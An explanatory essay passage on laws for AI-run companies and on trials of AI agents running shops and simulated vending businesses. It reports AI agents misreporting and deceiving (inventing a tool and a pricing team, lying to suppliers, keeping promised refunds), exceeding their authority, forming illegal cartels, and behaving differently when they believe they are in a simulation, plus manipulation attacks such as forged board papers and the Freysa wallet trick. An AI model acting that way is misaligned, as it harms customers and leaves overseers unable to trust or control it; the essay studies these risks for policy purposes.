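The error is understandable, because the government has promoted the idea as a "non-human" company. But according to PYMNTS, Milei wrote that companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners.

A chain of companies could still hide those owners or get rid of them. Argentina's present law forbids one single-member company to set up another. The bill would let one single-member company own another, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. A founder could then build a chain of automated companies, each the sole owner of the next. To leave no human at the top, she would have to make the chain circular or give the top company to an entity with no owner, perhaps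 abroad. Present law voids companies formed through reciprocal shareholdings, so a circular chain would be possible only if the new law dropped or weakened that rule. The duty to disclose ultimate owners would also be an obstacle if officials checked the disclosures. But La Nueva's *El Senado debate la ley de Sociedades que permite armar empresas* reports that the bill would stop public registries from adding their own restrictions and would let companies settle internal disputes under foreign law.

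The bill requires more human involvement in DAOs than in the other form, even though DAOs sound more autonomous. A DAO's administrators must be human, and the public registry must record who they are. Only members who have gone through identity checks can hold a share. Changing the software so that it no longer identifies the members is a ground for dissolving the DAO. Where money-laundering rules apply, one of the DAO's representatives must also serve as compliance officer.

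The Next Web's article points to another human, the promoter who sets up a DAO and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. This liability protects creditors only until the DAO is properly registered, when the DAO takes over those obligations and the promoter no longer owes them. Creditors would then have to rely on the DAO's assets, or show that an administrator had acted in bad faith, abused her powers or broken the rules.

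Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He argued that automated companies would have the same liability as ordinary corporations, and that Congress could adjust the rules as new situations came up (La Nación, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Martín Soria, an opposition senator, asked what the international body that fights money laundering would think, and how companies without human work would help the country develop. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the meeting ended without a committee report, which a bill normally needs before a vote. As of December 2026, no later step had been reported.

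A rival bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, shows that Argentina could modernise its company law without loosening this tie to people. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would also permit automated companies and DAOs, but it includes human responsibility in its title and would require companies to identify their real owners.

### Milei and Harari

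Milei compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early company with shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the company's most consequential act was burning down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. It built its capital, Batavia, on the site. Harari warned that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia", because a company with no clearly accountable human leaves a gap in responsibility that company law is supposed to prevent.

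Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials could act against a named company. Without that category, the same software might operate anyway, and nobody would know whom to sue.

Harari's example is weaker than it first appears. The Dutch East India Company burned the town even though it had directors, shareholders and a well-known governor-general. It was dangerous because it had an army and a government that tolerated what it did. The example is a good reason to worry about powerful companies, but it doesn't show that adding a human director would make one safe.

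Milei's reply is also incomplete. A name helps a victim who wants to sue, but the victim can collect only what the company owns. If a company with no human managers has $10,000 in the bank, a court could take little from it even if it is easy to identify. Naming the company is useful if the law also requires it to hold enough money or insurance and identifies the people who can stop it. Delaware's draft, whatever its faults, does include a capital requirement.

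### Why Delaware wants the business

Some American law professors doubt that companies need this new form. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia said that Delaware had no overall plan for the consequences and had given little detail on who would get into the sandbox. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker of the University of California expects an overly generous liability shield without a good policy reason.

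Patibanda-Sanchez rejects that description. She has said that Delaware is trying to define who is liable, not to protect people from liability. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject, given how many companies register there. Both sides could be right, because a legal form can make it clearer whom to sue while also letting the people who profit pay less.

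Delaware also has a financial motive. Company registrations bring the state more than $1 billion a year, and it has reason to fear losing them. An AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so even 1,000 of them would bring in only $1 million. Delaware would gain more by remaining the place where founders register by default if AI-run companies become common. The investor Mark Cuban advised governors who want more revenue that "first to market makes a killing," according to TechRadar.

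Frank Burns, a Democrat in Delaware's House of Representatives, sees the AIC as a way to earn that money by offering a liability shield. He thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier AI models. He also doubts the safeguards, because the drafters did much of their work before recent security breaches by AI agents became public.

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. Comer was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". He asked for all of the Meyer administration's documents on the policy by 9 November. Meyer questioned why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him five days before an election, and said the state would wait for the politics to calm down and then do what was right for its people.

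Delaware gave its critics some reason for suspicion. Its Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the framework, but Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. The sum is small, but Norm Ai is helping to shape the rules for AI-run businesses and may sell services to them. Burns pointed out that the pressure from Washington could cost Delaware much more than the AIC would bring in, because Congress could take over company law and end the state's special position.

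### Laws that deny AI personhood

Other states have instead ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho decided in 2022 not to grant personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects or elements of the environment. North Dakota wrote a similar exclusion into its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood.

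Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, supports the same principle. He wrote in the debate over Argentina's bill that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. But an AI system can direct a great deal of property without legal standing of its own. In Delaware's draft, the company is the legal person and the agent is its manager. A law that only denies AI personhood would leave this arrangement largely unchanged.

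A bill introduced in Ohio's House of Representatives in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company. It would be much harder to stop a human manager from approving whatever an AI system recommends, which may be the more common arrangement.

### Companies that AI runs and people own

*How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp as a way to hold someone responsible when an AI agent causes harm. An agent can run as thousands of copies, change the model it uses, or disappear afterward, so a victim may be unable to show which AI system was responsible or who was using it. If agents did business only through A-corps, each action would be traceable to a company that a court could fine and a human owner it could locate.

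The proposal also relies on the AI systems' own interests. An agent that needs the A-corp's money to pursue its goals has a reason to stop agents with different goals from spending that money or ruining the company with lawsuits. The agents inside one A-corp should therefore come to share fairly stable goals, which makes a fine more likely to change their behaviour. This is plausible for agents that make long-term plans, but less convincing for a system that only does its current task and doesn't care whether the company survives.

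*How to Count AIs* responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that something must receive the returns from automation, and that companies with human owners are better recipients than software nobody can identify. This argument holds only if the human owners are real. If another company could own an A-corp, the law would have to trace the chain of ownership to its end, as it would in Delaware.

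| Form | Who manages it | Who owns it | How people could drop out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Software | Nobody | The last member resigns, if courts allow it |
| Delaware's AIC | An AI agent | One individual or Delaware entity | The entity's own owner is a trust, a foundation or the AIC itself |
| Argentina's automated company | AI may do the ordinary work | The owners its company type requires | A chain of companies ends in something ownerless |
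| Argentina's DAO | Human administrators | Identified members | The administrators only sign what the software decides |
| A-corp | AI agents | People | Ownership becomes nominal |

### When companies can choose their law

Delaware and Argentina both argue that AI-run businesses will exist regardless of the law, so a responsible government should attract them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that unless the United States gives these businesses a careful legal framework, they will move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

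This is a reasonable argument for having some legal form, but a weaker one for making that form generous. A founder who wants to escape the courts won't choose a programme with capital checks and a committee that can shut her company down. Delaware would mostly attract founders who are willing to follow rules, and many of them could use an ordinary LLC with a human manager. In those cases, the state has to show that removing the manager brings enough benefit to justify the extra risk to everyone else.

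LoPucki feared that competition for registrations would make it nearly impossible for any government to control algorithmic entities. The two bills give that fear some support. When Delaware's legislature backed the sandbox in 2025, Senator Stephanie Hansen said it would put the state "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. Argentina's government wants low corporate taxes and unregulated AI to attract companies from around the world. Both governments have a more direct interest in attracting companies than in what those companies do elsewhere.

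But governments can still set conditions for foreign companies that operate in their territory. Germany, for example, could require a company to name a living person who controls it before it can hold property there. American states have less freedom to set such conditions for companies formed in other states, because they generally accept those companies and can't bar them from interstate trade. Congress could set a common rule, such as requiring every chain of ownership to end in people with the power to replace the managing system. It could also require a new check whenever ownership changes anywhere along the chain.

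## How well AI systems run businesses and what they do with money

The drafts in Delaware and Argentina would let AI systems run companies, but the best-documented attempts so far have involved vending machines, a shop and a café. Most of these trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to find out where they fail. The trials bring the company publicity, so its most entertaining anecdotes may not be typical.

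### The office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on the messaging app Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler. The instructions told Claudius to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published version of the instructions leaves the starting balance blank.

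The shop lost money. A customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed this out, it announced it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also claimed for several hours to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

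Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, could always see what each item had cost, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic thinks requiring this research was one of the most useful changes. The shop expanded to New York and London, and by the end it had few weeks with a loss. People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and approved every purchase.

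Anthropic also put Claudius under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes the two agents' similar blind spots to their running on the same model. This is a small, real example of the problem with using one AI system to check another that makes the same mistakes.

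Neither agent noticed when a deal was illegal. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

A more serious weakness was that people could take over the business by talking to Claudius. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for that name. After someone suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to retake control.

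Wall Street Journal reporters went further when they tested the system in their newsroom. One showed Claudius forged papers in which a board of directors suspended Cash's authority and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius treated the papers as real, according to a passage from the newspaper's account quoted on Hacker News. The machine gave away its entire stock and went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If a large firm had this weakness, whoever deceived it could control it, whether or not they owned any shares.

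Andon Labs saw similar results at other offices. By August 2025 it had placed seven vending machines, run by six different AI models, at AI and technology companies. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from the company's staff. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

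### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and that the three-year lease costs $7,500 a month. Luna found contractors to decorate the shop, interviewed applicants and hired two people at $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

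Luna kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet but put them on sale in the shop. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. Luna also didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI system. It told one interviewee that it had no face only after she apologised for not being able to see it.

The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day and one employee's eight-hour shift costs at least $176, so the calculation makes sense only if the $500 is what remains after paying for the goods. In September, a reporter for the news site SFGATE found the shop without customers and still losing money.

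Andon Labs also rented a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona the lease, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) has a more positive headline than the known figures support. The news tracker Distill Intelligence puts sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, less than $5,000, and says that Mona lost money on one event in return for publicity. Sales alone don't show whether the café made a profit after paying rent.

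None of these agents owned its business. Andon Labs signed both leases. In San Francisco it obtained the permits and legally employs the staff, and people at Andon Labs sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift. Claudius was instructed that it owned a vending machine, but only as a role in the test. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up that shop, chose which model ran it and could shut it down. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that none of its vending agents had refused maintenance or tried to avoid a shutdown.

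### A year in a simulated business

Testing models in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. A model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine without help for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices, pay daily fees and deal with late deliveries, refund requests and wholesalers who try to cheat it. The score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five runs.

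TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives three leading models' scores from early 2026. The later scores come from the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* as of late September.

| Model | Average balance after a simulated year |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $8,017 |
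| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | $9,047 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 |

The best score nearly doubled in about seven months. It is still only a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That estimate is for good play, so it doesn't show that an ordinary shopkeeper would beat the models.

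Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than the older Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run, mostly for a worthless membership. It also often left its vending machine nearly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Andon Labs suspects that the model's long reasoning kept filling its working memory, which forced it to shorten its record of what had happened.

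### Lies, cartels and unpaid refunds

The agents in the office shops lost money by trying too hard to please their customers. In the simulation, several later models treated customers and suppliers badly to make more money. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a simulated customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

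Misconduct is easier to study in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models run competing vending machines in the same place and can write to one another. Opus 4.6 and a rival there agreed on a price for bottled water. Such price fixing is a crime in the United States, because customers pay more when sellers stop competing.

The models also cheated one another. In a July 2026 trial, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The simulated customers nearly always choose the cheapest drink, so undercutting by one cent can win nearly all the sales. If the three sold 100 bottles each at $2.15, each would make $65. A seller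 who took all 300 sales at $2.14 would make $192. The agreement was illegal, and breaking it would also save customers a cent per bottle.

Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all its runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It invented offers from competing suppliers to get lower prices, and it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also started a wholesale business without being asked. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, it offered rivals a bulk discount if they let it dictate their retail prices.

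Claude Fable 5 had behaved similarly in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it, calling it market stabilisation. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not firmly established.

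### Whether misconduct paid, and whether instructions changed it

In the Arena, the worst-behaved models did not reliably win, which bears on the earlier question of whether competition would favour firms that ignore human interests. GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to collude and still finished ahead of Fable 5, which came last of three. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own product, but Andon Labs' later results fit what he said.

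These comparisons don't separate the effects of honesty and skill. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but mostly because it fell for scams and ran out of stock. Some of the gap may have come from honesty, since Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing a competing offer is an easy way to do that. A fair test would vary a model's willingness to lie while keeping its skills the same.

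The vending agents gave away less for a while when staff or friendly customers reminded them that they were supposed to make a profit. Better prompts also reduced Claudius's discounts. But some agents kept offering discounts after Andon Labs had explicitly told them not to.

Training seems to matter at least as much as instructions, since GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had the same task in the Arena and behaved very differently. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model may avoid what is easy to detect more than what is most harmful, but warns against reading much into one evaluation. The older Sonnet 4.5 turned down a cartel and wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains, whereas Opus 4.8 usually seemed to be avoiding punishment when it turned one down. An owner would have more reason to trust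 a manager with Sonnet 4.5's stated motive, because the motive to avoid punishment disappears when nobody is watching.

The models often wrote that they were in a simulation, which is the best reason to doubt that they would behave the same way in a real shop. Fable 5 considered not paying customers because they were only part of the simulation. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's own assessment found Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, responds that nobody has established that AI models can tell a test from reality as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. He is right that this needs evidence, because an AI manager that treats customers fairly only when it thinks they are real will sometimes guess wrong and treat real customers unfairly.

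The agents running the real machines also made false statements, but mostly to satisfy a customer. One agent, running on GPT-5, falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and described the tool in detail when Andon Labs asked about it. Another invented a pricing team of four named people when a customer asked who made sure that prices were fair. Such answers would be a serious problem for any board that relies on the AI system managing its company to explain what the company is doing.

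None of these agents is known to have kept money for goals of its own. They pursued the profit target they were given or the approval of whoever was talking to them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, another trial of Claude buying and selling, one person let Claude spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

### From a vending machine to a large firm

The trials are good evidence that an AI system can do most of the everyday tasks of running a small business, and that it can lose money doing them. They are weaker evidence about how well it would run a large firm. A delivery company with 20,000 drivers has lawyers, accountants and managers who would probably have stopped the onion contract, and its customers don't try to trick it for fun. On the other hand, the agents had people to approve purchases and rescue them from bad decisions, and Andon Labs could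 absorb losses that would have closed an ordinary shop.

Small trials can also miss rare disasters. If an agent did something ruinous in one year out of ten, five simulated years would have a 59% chance of including no such failure. A firm that used the same agent in 1,000 branches should expect about 100 of these failures a year, and many might happen at once if the branches faced the same situation.

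The misconduct is more worrying for large firms than the incompetence, because developers are already reducing the latter. The simulated cartels show that some models will break rules they can state correctly when those rules get in the way of a profit target. AI agents also acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems in 2026. But human managers have long fixed prices too, and Andon Labs did not test people in the same simulation. The results therefore don't show that an automated firm would behave worse than a firm with human managers and the same target.

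Andon Labs' experience gives some support to the argument that checking will fall behind. With seven vending machines, its staff could read almost all customer conversations, but not everything the agents wrote to themselves and one another. The company used other AI systems to look for misconduct in the rest. To save money, it showed them only short stretches of the record, so they often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. Longer reviews afterwards helped. Since the agents running seven vending machines already write more than their supervisors can read, a national delivery company run by AI agents would need much better oversight tools.

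### Wallets and keys

Luna could spend money only because Andon Labs gave it a card, which the company could cancel. By contrast, whoever has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, which is a secret number, can send the money in it, and the network doesn't check whether the sender is a person.

The best-known AI system with a cryptocurrency wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey set up in 2024 to post on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October someone created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, the bot promoted it, and people sent some of the coins to the bot's wallet. Within weeks the wallet was worth more than $1 million on paper. Ayrey controlled the wallet and reviewed the bot's posts, though headlines called the bot an AI millionaire.

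Later agents had more direct power over their money, and people soon found ways to take it. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa instructed it never to give away the contents of its wallet, then charged the public a fee for each attempt to get it to do so. The 482nd attempt won about $47,000 by tricking the agent into treating its command for sending money as one for receiving it. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrencies, and used the panel to order the agent directly to send away roughly $100,000.

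Developers can also lock a key inside sealed hardware that they can't read. A group tried this in October 2024 with a bot. For a set period, only the bot had access to its X password and wallet key. The people who run such hardware can still switch it off, but then nobody can spend the money unless someone has arranged a backup.

An AI agent that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it but doesn't own that money. An AI system isn't a legal person, so the money legally belongs to someone else, perhaps the developer or a company behind the project. A court could order that owner to pay a debt, but the order would achieve little if only the agent could move the money, because the owner would own it in name only. With an ordinary bank account, the court could order the bank to freeze the money, whatever the agent did.

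### Manfred's company in Ohio

In May 2026, a business called ClawBank claimed that its AI agent Manfred had registered a company in Ohio. ClawBank was promoting its own agent, and even if the claim is true, it is less significant than it may seem.

Forming a limited liability company in Ohio mainly requires a short form, a fee and the name of someone in the state who can receive legal papers. The form doesn't have to list the owners. An entry in the state's register would show that the company exists, but not whether software filled in the form without help, who paid the fee or who owns the company. If Manfred did complete the form, that wouldn't make it the company's owner, just as a clerk or registration service doesn't own the companies it registers.

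A company also needs more than registration to do much business. To get a federal tax number, it generally has to name a person as the responsible party, and American banks have to identify the people behind a company before opening an account. Proving that Manfred's company was free of human control would require its operating agreement, the name on its tax application and the list of people who can sign for its bank account, and those documents would probably lead back to a person.

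## Proposals for keeping resources answerable to people

Banks and tax offices already make it hard for a company with no person behind it to do business. Some reformers want laws everywhere to require companies to have a responsible person. Others would move the profits of automated firms to the public, or try to make the AI systems that run those firms loyal. A more surprising proposal is to let AI systems own property.

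### A person behind every company

Shareholders can replace a managing system only if the company has shareholders. A law could require every chain of ownership to end in living people, and let a court wind up any company whose chain doesn't.

*How to Count AIs* describes a national registry that would record each A-corp, its human owners and a digital key. When an AI agent offers to sign a contract for a van, the seller's computer would check the agent's signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. The registry could also show that the agent may spend up to $10,000 but may not lease land. Investigators could learn the owner's name, though the seller wouldn't need to.

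Some firms would register voluntarily to win their customers' trust. That would not help a pedestrian hit by an automated van, who never chose to deal with the company. Agents can also lie about who is behind them, and some of those who deal with them, such as money launderers, prefer not to know. *How to Count AIs* therefore proposes requiring agents to register and businesses to check them, as banks check their customers. A business that failed to check might share the liability for any harm, and unregistered agents might lose access to banks and payment networks. Banks and suppliers would do most of the everyday enforcement, backed by the courts.

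A registry can prove that an owner exists, but not that she controls anything. A company could pay someone $50,000 a year to hold the title and sign whatever its managing system sends her. Regulators could make control harder to fake by requiring a yearly drill in which the owner replaces the managing system for a week. Even that drill wouldn't show whether she could overrule the system on a contract she didn't understand.

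A strict ownership rule would also outlaw some useful organisations, such as charities and Denmark's industrial foundations, which have no human owners. To allow them, the law would have to accept human trustees instead, but trustees can also end up merely signing off on decisions.

Making a named person answer for the company would restore some of the fear of punishment that automation removes. Since 2016 British banks have had to put a senior manager in charge of each main part of the business, and regulators can fine that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. It makes more sense to punish the named person for things she controls, such as failing to keep records, test the off switch or limit what the system may spend, than for anything the system does. Punishing her for things she could not have prevented would be unfair, and careful people would refuse the job.

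Requiring companies to hold capital, as Delaware's draft does, gives victims something to collect. Requiring them to carry insurance also gives the insurer a reason to watch them. Suppose an insurer covers accidents of up to $20 million and expects one every 500 years. It needs about $40,000 a year to cover them. If a tested off switch halves the risk, the insurer can offer a $20,000 discount to companies that have one. The discount works much like the conditions a lender puts on a loan. But an insurer prices only the harm it may have to pay for, and a board's gradual loss of understanding of its own company doesn't give victims grounds to sue.

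### Taxing what people no longer earn

Ownership rules could succeed and still leave most people with nothing, because the rules would be met even if there were only a few owners. Governments in rich countries also depend heavily on taxing wages, and wages would shrink just as more people needed help.

The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, plan for two stages. They would rely mainly on taxing consumption in the first stage, when machines do most of the work but people still do most of the buying. Such a tax applies however people fund their spending, including from old fortunes, and doesn't make saving less attractive. They would tax a household's robot cleaning service but not a factory's robots, because taxing those would discourage investment.

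They would also tax *rents*, meaning returns above what makes an investment worthwhile. A monopoly or a rare piece of land can earn them. In principle the state could take nearly all of a rent without reducing production, but it's hard to tell a rent from a fair reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

A consumption tax would collect little from Stray Freight, the imaginary firm that spends its profits on warehouses nobody asked for. In the later stage that Korinek and Lockwood describe, such firms fill the economy, and AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that benefit no person. Taxing capital then becomes the main way to secure any resources for people. Korinek and Lockwood compare this tax to harvesting a growing tree, because a heavier harvest now leaves a smaller tree later.

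In their model, one AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it uses part of its resources for its own goals. The government takes a share τ of the rest for people to live on, and the entity reinvests what remains. The best tax rate turns out to be

τ* = 1 − β,

where β is the weight people give to wellbeing next year compared with this year. With a common estimate of 0.96 for β, the rate is 4%. It doesn't depend on how productive the machines are or what the entity wants, but this is because of a convenient assumption about how much people gain from extra consumption. If people care more about keeping their consumption even over time, and capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%.

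Suppose the entity's $100 trillion has grown to $120 trillion when the tax is due. A 4% tax gives people $4.8 trillion, and an 11% tax gives them $13.2 trillion. But the lower tax leaves more to grow, and after 14 years it brings in more money per year than the higher one.

People do well in this model because their income rises every year, but they never own anything. The tax restores their claim on the surplus but gives them no say over the capital. The entity in the model also never hides its assets, moves abroad or lobbies for a lower rate.

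The tax could slow the growth of indifferent entities. In the earlier example, entities that started with 1% of all wealth and grew 5 percentage points faster than everyone else owned half of it after 92 years. With a 4% tax on their wealth, they would take 460 years to reach half if people spent the proceeds. If people saved the proceeds, the entities' share would level off at 20%.

Tax offices could base a harvesting tax on the existing corporate income tax, but they would have to change it to cover the ordinary return on capital. That return is now roughly exempt because companies can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment.

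### Giving people the shares

The public could also own part of the automated firms, either through a public investment fund that holds shares for everyone or through *Universal Basic Capital*, which would give each citizen a holding. Korinek and Lockwood like both because they work as insurance. The shares would probably become very valuable if AI replaces most workers, just as income from wages disappears. If AI achieves less than expected, the shares would earn modest returns, but people would still have wages.

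Shares and taxes divide a firm's profits between spending and reinvestment differently. Suppose a group of automated firms is worth $100 billion and earns $7 billion a year, and all its other owners reinvest all their earnings.

| Measure | People spend | People reinvest | Others reinvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $0 | $7 billion |
| A 4% yearly tax on the firms' wealth | $4 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
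| A public fund owns 40% and spends 3% of its value a year | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Citizens own 40% directly and spend all their returns | $2.8 billion | $0 | $4.2 billion |

The tax pays people the most in the first year. The public fund pays the least, but its holding grows by 4% a year. The other owners' holdings grow by 7%, so the public's share of the firms slowly falls. To keep its 40% share, the fund would have to pay out nothing, leaving no money for people who need it for rent.

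A fund with 40% of the votes could also help replace a firm's managers, which a tax office can't do. But politicians would control those votes, and they could cut the payments too. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

Individual shares are harder for a government to take back but easier for their owners to lose. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for a little cash, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also leave people stuck with shares in badly run companies. A government could instead let citizens move their holdings between funds without cashing them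 in, as many pension schemes do.

Some people have proposed a *windfall clause*, in which an AI company promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits. Signing costs the company almost nothing, since most companies never earn such profits. But a company that does earn them may by then be rich enough to fight anyone who tries to hold it to the promise.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) points out that big changes in public finance, such as the modern income tax and value added tax, came in response to big changes in the economy, sometimes late. A late response to automation would be riskier than in the past, because people who have lost their jobs may have less power to demand a new tax.

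### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

A tax will raise little money if the systems that keep companies' accounts falsify them. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. These agents would serve their owners loyally within the limits of the law.

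Requiring AI agents to refuse illegal actions would replace the check provided by clerks who won't write false invoices and officials who won't carry out unlawful orders. A government could enforce the requirement by refusing to buy or license agents that fail a test of whether they follow the law. The tests would have to measure what an agent does as well as what it knows, since in a simulation Claude Fable 5 called price fixing illegal and later proposed it anyway.

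A more troubling problem arises when the law itself is bad. Ceaușescu fell because his soldiers stopped obeying him, and a law-following army might have kept firing if his decrees were valid. Agents could treat the constitution as the highest law and refuse decrees that violate it, but the ruler may have chosen the judges who interpret it.

Obedience to the law also does little about gradual loss of control. A board breaks no law by reading shorter summaries each year.

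### Delegates and buying groups

If savers rely on AI assistants to monitor companies and vote their shares, they can keep the assistants acting in their interest by switching providers, as long as they notice when an assistant serves them badly.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the idea to government. They worry that an automated company could get permits for a project that displaces thousands of people before those people can object. AI delegates could negotiate for them as fast as the company acts. Some researchers would have such delegates use people's past preferences to predict what they would approve. Edelman and colleagues object that these delegates wouldn't be accountable, and that people change their minds when circumstances change.

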